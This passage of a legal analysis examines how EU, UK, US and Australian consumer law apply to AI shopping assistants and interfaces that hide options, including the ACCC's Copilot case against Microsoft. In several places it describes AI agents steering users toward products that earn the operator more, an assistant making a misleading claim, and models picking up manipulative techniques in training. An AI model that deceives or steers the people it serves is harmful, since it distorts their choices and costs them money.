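| The technique materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Yes, if a missing kettle would have changed the shopper's choice | Yes, if the user doesn't know that free debt advice exists |
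| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Buys a $42 kettle instead of a $30 one | Takes an expensive loan |
| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Very unlikely | Plausible, since the debt can grow for years |

It is difficult to show that a silent omission meets the first condition. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information. A page that shows four kettles and makes no claim about them presents nothing false. Alexa's misleading claim that it had no access to information about American-made reels fits the description better.

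The ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those that aim to, even though the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. According to the guidelines, a system can also pick up manipulative techniques from its training without anyone having designed them. The company need not have intended the harm, according to the Act's introductory text. An operator therefore can't escape the ban just by showing that nobody wrote an instruction to mislead.

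Most shopping pages fall outside the ban because they don't cause enough harm. Under the guidelines, harm can be financial, physical or psychological, and its severity, scale and reversibility all matter. Losing $12 on a kettle is trivial for one person. If a million shoppers each lost $12, a regulator could point out that the Act also covers harm to groups, but it is uncertain whether a court would add up such small losses.

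The Act's introductory text also says that common and legitimate commercial practices are not harmful manipulation in themselves, provided they comply with the law, which protects an honest shortlist. A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), may be easier to apply to the debt assistant. It covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, and it requires significant harm but not a deceptive technique.

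Breaking either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Dark patterns and recommender systems

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for online platforms, which store information from their users and make it public. A marketplace with independent sellers is an online platform, but a retailer that sells only its own stock is not. Search engines are a separate category. A stand-alone chatbot is harder to classify because it writes its own answers.

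Article 25 forbids platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. This wording is broad enough to cover a page that hides options, and, unlike the AI Act, it doesn't require significant harm. The Commission relied on Article 25 in December 2025 when it fined the social network X €120 million, partly because X sold blue checkmarks that users could mistake for proof of identity.

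However, Article 25 doesn't apply to practices that the EU's consumer or data protection law covers. Consumer law covers most dealings between a business and its customers, so it will usually govern a misleading list of kettles.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommendations, and why. A marketplace could comply with a paragraph that mentions price, reviews and past purchases. A shopper who read it would still not know that a particular page had left out 16 kettles.

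Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as someone's preferences or behaviour. The Commission designates which services count as very large, generally because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Auditors could also use the version without profiling as a baseline to measure what personalization removes. This comparison would not reveal a preference for own-brand kettles that the operator applies to everyone.

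### Misleading omissions and ranking criteria

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the main EU law against misleading customers. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), its proposed replacement, describes the directive in its explanatory text as a general safety net. The directive protects consumers before, during and after a purchase, and applies to companies outside the EU that target customers inside it.

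Under Article 7, a business misleads by omission if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, and the omission is likely to change that decision. Authorities must consider the limits of the medium, such as a small screen, but don't have to prove intent to mislead.

The criterion a marketplace uses to select kettles may be material, because someone who reads "Kettles for you" might choose differently after learning that the marketplace had picked the four that earn it the most commission. It would be hard to argue that the existence of every missing kettle is also material. Shoppers know that a page showing four kettles is a selection, and a notice listing the other 16 would defeat the purpose of selecting.

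When a business lets consumers search for products from different sellers, the directive requires it to explain the main ranking criteria and their relative importance in a section that users can reach directly from the results. The rule applies whatever technology produces the ranking. Ordinary search engines are exempt because a separate EU law has required them to publish similar information.

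The directive also bans businesses from showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher position. A seller can pay indirectly, for example by accepting a higher commission, so a marketplace that selects kettles by commission could break this rule even if no seller bought an advertisement.

These rules leave two gaps. First, a retailer that promotes its own kettles because they earn more profit has not obviously received a payment, and the duty to explain rankings doesn't cover a shop that is the only seller on its site. Second, the law defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, so an operator could argue that a kettle missing from the page has no prominence to explain. Accepting that argument, however, would give operators a reason to remove products instead of demoting them.

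### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text before it becomes law, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

The proposal would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that enforcement is the main reason for the change, since the Commission can enforce consumer rules itself only if they apply directly. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU. National authorities currently enforce these rules, and in coordinated cross-border cases their maximum fines must be at least 4%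 of turnover in the countries concerned.

Article 10 of the proposal would ban interfaces designed or run "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but the new rule would apply to every business with an online interface, including retailers that sell only their own stock, which Article 25 does not cover.

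The phrase about distorting economic behaviour seems the most useful for undisclosed narrowing, because an authority could apply it without deciding whether an omission is deception or manipulation. It could still be difficult to apply, because any shortlist changes what people buy, and the authority would have to distinguish an unfair distortion from the ordinary effect of a recommendation.

An annex would list designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power but want it to cover the whole list of banned practices, including offline ones. They also point out that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. This could matter for a free assistant whose users never buy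 anything through it.

The proposal's effect on agents that shop for people is less clear. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, says the proposal regulates AI shopping agents, among other things. On the day of publication, Sibony and colleagues listed protection in relation to AI agents among the questions that still needed careful study.

### British guidance on AI agents

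The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has applied existing consumer law to AI agents. Its *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) warns that agents could steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less, and that detailed personalization could make this steering harder to see. The CMA considers it likely to be unlawful for an agent to steer, pressure or mislead people in ways that harm their economic interests.

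The CMA published guidance for businesses at the same time. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, a business is responsible under the guidance for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A shop whose rented model favours famous brands, although nobody intended it, therefore has to test the agent, monitor it and correct it quickly.

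The advice on comparison services comes closest to a rule about narrowing users' choices. These services have to disclose how much of the market they cover, what data they searched, how they rank the results and any links with suppliers. A comparison assistant that followed this advice would tell the shopper if it had searched only three retailers or if one of them paid it.

A retailer's assistant may not count as a comparison service, since shoppers expect it to search only that retailer's products. A general chatbot that compares kettles from many shops looks much more like one. The guidance is the CMA's interpretation of the law, and a court could disagree, but ignoring it would be risky because the CMA can now fine companies up to 10% of their annual global turnover.

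### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. An omission can be deceptive when it creates a half-truth, meaning that a company says something but leaves out a fact that would change its meaning. The FTC has long distinguished this from pure silence on a subject, which usually isn't deceptive.

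In a 2020 case, the FTC alleged that LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, claimed its rankings were objective but sold the higher positions to companies. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle. The claim of objectivity was central to the allegation, so an assistant that lists four kettles without describing how it chose them would be harder to challenge as deceptive.

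The test for unfairness is whether a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. This test doesn't depend on any claim. Small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury, so it suits overpriced kettles better than the AI Act does. Shoppers also can't easily avoid an omission they don't know about.

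The operator would reply that a short list saves people time, but a fairly chosen list of the same length would save just as much. The FTC would still have to choose a reference set of kettles and show that the operator's list left out better ones.

The senators who asked the FTC to examine Amazon's and Walmart's assistants have a simpler deception argument, because Alexa made a statement that the FTC can check. Section 5 is weak on penalties, however. The FTC can order a company to stop, but it usually can't seek fines unless the company has broken a more specific rule or an earlier order. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made it harder for the FTC to obtain refunds for consumers.

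### Microsoft's undisclosed cheaper plan

In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft over the way it had added Copilot, its AI assistant, to Microsoft 365 subscriptions. The case is the clearest test of whether hiding an option is unlawful. It involves ordinary emails, and no AI system selected what subscribers saw, but the legal argument would also apply to a page that an AI system had built.

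The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* reports that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that its prices were going up. The annual price of a Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159, and that of a Family plan from A$139 to A$179. The ACCC alleges that two emails and a blog post gave subscribers the impression that they had to either accept Copilot and the new price or cancel.

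A third option, the "Classic" plans, kept the existing features at the old price, without Copilot. To find them, a subscriber had to open the subscriptions page of their account, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft hid the plans deliberately so that more people would pay for Copilot.

Subscribers therefore learned of two of the three options, which would be a coverage of 67%. A Personal plan subscriber with no use for Copilot lost A$50 a year. If all 2.7 million subscribers had paid the increase for one year, they would have paid between A$108 million and A$135 million more in total. The omission cost them at most this much, because some would have chosen Copilot anyway.

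PPC Land's *Microsoft faces court over alleged Copilot deception of 2.7 million* reports that the ACCC relies on sections 18 and 29 of the Australian Consumer Law. Section 18 bans misleading or deceptive conduct in general, and section 29 bans particular false claims, such as those about prices. Under section 29, the court can impose a penalty for each breach of up to A$50 million or three times the benefit to the company, whichever is greater. If the benefit can't be calculated, the maximum is the greater of A$50 million and 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach.

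Microsoft apologized on 6 November 2025, ten days after the ACCC filed the case. In a statement quoted in Cyber Daily's *We're sorry*, it said that "in hindsight, we could have been clearer" about the plan without AI. It also offered refunds. According to an email a subscriber posted on Microsoft Learn (2025), customers who switched to Personal Classic by the end of 2025 would get back the difference in price, starting from their first renewal after 30 November 2024.

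Microsoft is contesting the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, describes the defence as of July 2026. Microsoft accepts that the emails and the original blog post did not mention the Classic plans. It argues that the plans were a "retention offer", a temporary deal for people who had already started to cancel, and were inferior because they would not receive new AI features. On this view, the cancellation page was the right place to mention them.

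Microsoft also points out that its emails invited subscribers to manage or cancel their subscriptions, and that a support article and another blog post in January 2025 mentioned the Classic plans. The argument about the emails resembles an operator's claim that anyone could have clicked "Show all", but it is weaker because a link for managing a subscription doesn't show that a cheaper plan exists.

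Under Australian law, silence can be misleading if people would reasonably expect the company to disclose the information. Maddocks thinks Microsoft will struggle, because a message that lists someone's choices but omits a cheaper one can be a misleading half-truth. Courts consider the overall impression on an ordinary reader, so the later articles may not correct any misleading impression the emails gave. There was no sign of a judgment by early December 2026.

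If the ACCC wins on this argument, the decision would matter most for AI systems that present their options as complete. A shopper who sees four kettles assumes that others exist, but a customer whose assistant says "you can renew at the new price or cancel" has no reason to look for a third option. An agent that reports finding only one suitable flight similarly implies that there are no others.

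European authorities are examining the same change to Microsoft's subscriptions. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation in June. It is considering whether Microsoft gave people too little information and whether it used an aggressive practice that unduly restricted their freedom of choice. If the authority finds an aggressive practice, it will be treating the conduct as pressure as well as a failure to inform.

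The CMA followed in July. The Next Web's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026) gives the British price of a Personal plan as £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without. New British rules on subscription contracts are not due until spring 2027, according to TLT's *CMA launch consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*, so the CMA is using existing consumer law. The CMA has made no finding and promises an update by the end of 2026, according to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026).

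### Who can obtain the evidence?

The ACCC could discover the missing option without access to Microsoft's software because consumers reported it, some after finding the Classic plan while cancelling, and people discussed it on forums such as Reddit. The emails gave investigators a fixed text to examine. An AI-generated page may differ for every user and disappear when the user closes it, so investigators will depend much more on the operator's records.

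| Who is asking | Legal route | What they can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user in the EU | Right of access under data protection law | Personal data the company holds, such as stored preferences and conversations | Usually not the ranking rules, and nothing about other users |
| An approved researcher | Article 40 of the DSA | Internal data from very large platforms and search engines | The research must concern risks to society in the EU |
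| The European Commission | Its investigation powers under the DSA | Explanations of algorithms and access to databases | Mainly very large platforms and search engines |
| The FTC | Compulsory demands for documents and reports | Internal messages, instructions and test results | The FTC has to decide to investigate |

Article 40 is the most promising route for independent audits. A researcher applies to the national regulator responsible for the platform. The researcher must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, explain why the data are necessary and keep them secure. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. Detailed rules for this procedure took effect in October 2025.

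The research must help to identify or understand "systemic risks" in the EU, or assess what the platform does about them. These risks include harm to fundamental rights, and the law specifically mentions consumer protection. A study of whether a very large marketplace's assistant hides cheaper products could therefore qualify. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It could easily raise the second objection to a request for ranking rules or system prompts.

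Article 40 also gives researchers a simpler right to access data that are already public on very large services. The Commission fined X partly for obstructing this kind of access. Public data can show which kettles appear on ordinary pages, but not which ones an assistant considered and dropped in a private conversation.

Specific claims are easier for authorities to challenge, because the 2005 directive lets national courts and authorities require a business to prove its factual claims. A retailer that describes products as "chosen by price and reviews" may have to produce evidence for it. A vaguer heading such as "Kettles for you" gives the authority less to check. The Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring gatekeepers to demonstrate that they comply.

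Investigators can't use any of these powers to recover a record that nobody kept. To work out why a kettle was missing, an investigator would want the user's request, the list of candidates, the system prompt, the model version and the ranking rules in force at the time. The AI Act requires automatic logs for systems it classes as high-risk, but a shopping assistant normally isn't one. A platform that never stored the candidates could truthfully tell a researcher that it doesn't have them.

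EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, proposed in February that services whose systems influence decisions should have to produce evidence of compliance by keeping design logs, running fairness tests and completing impact assessments. Storing every candidate option for every request would be expensive and would create a detailed record of what people search for. An operator could limit both problems by keeping every version of its system prompt and ranking rules, but full records for only a random sample of requests, without users' names.
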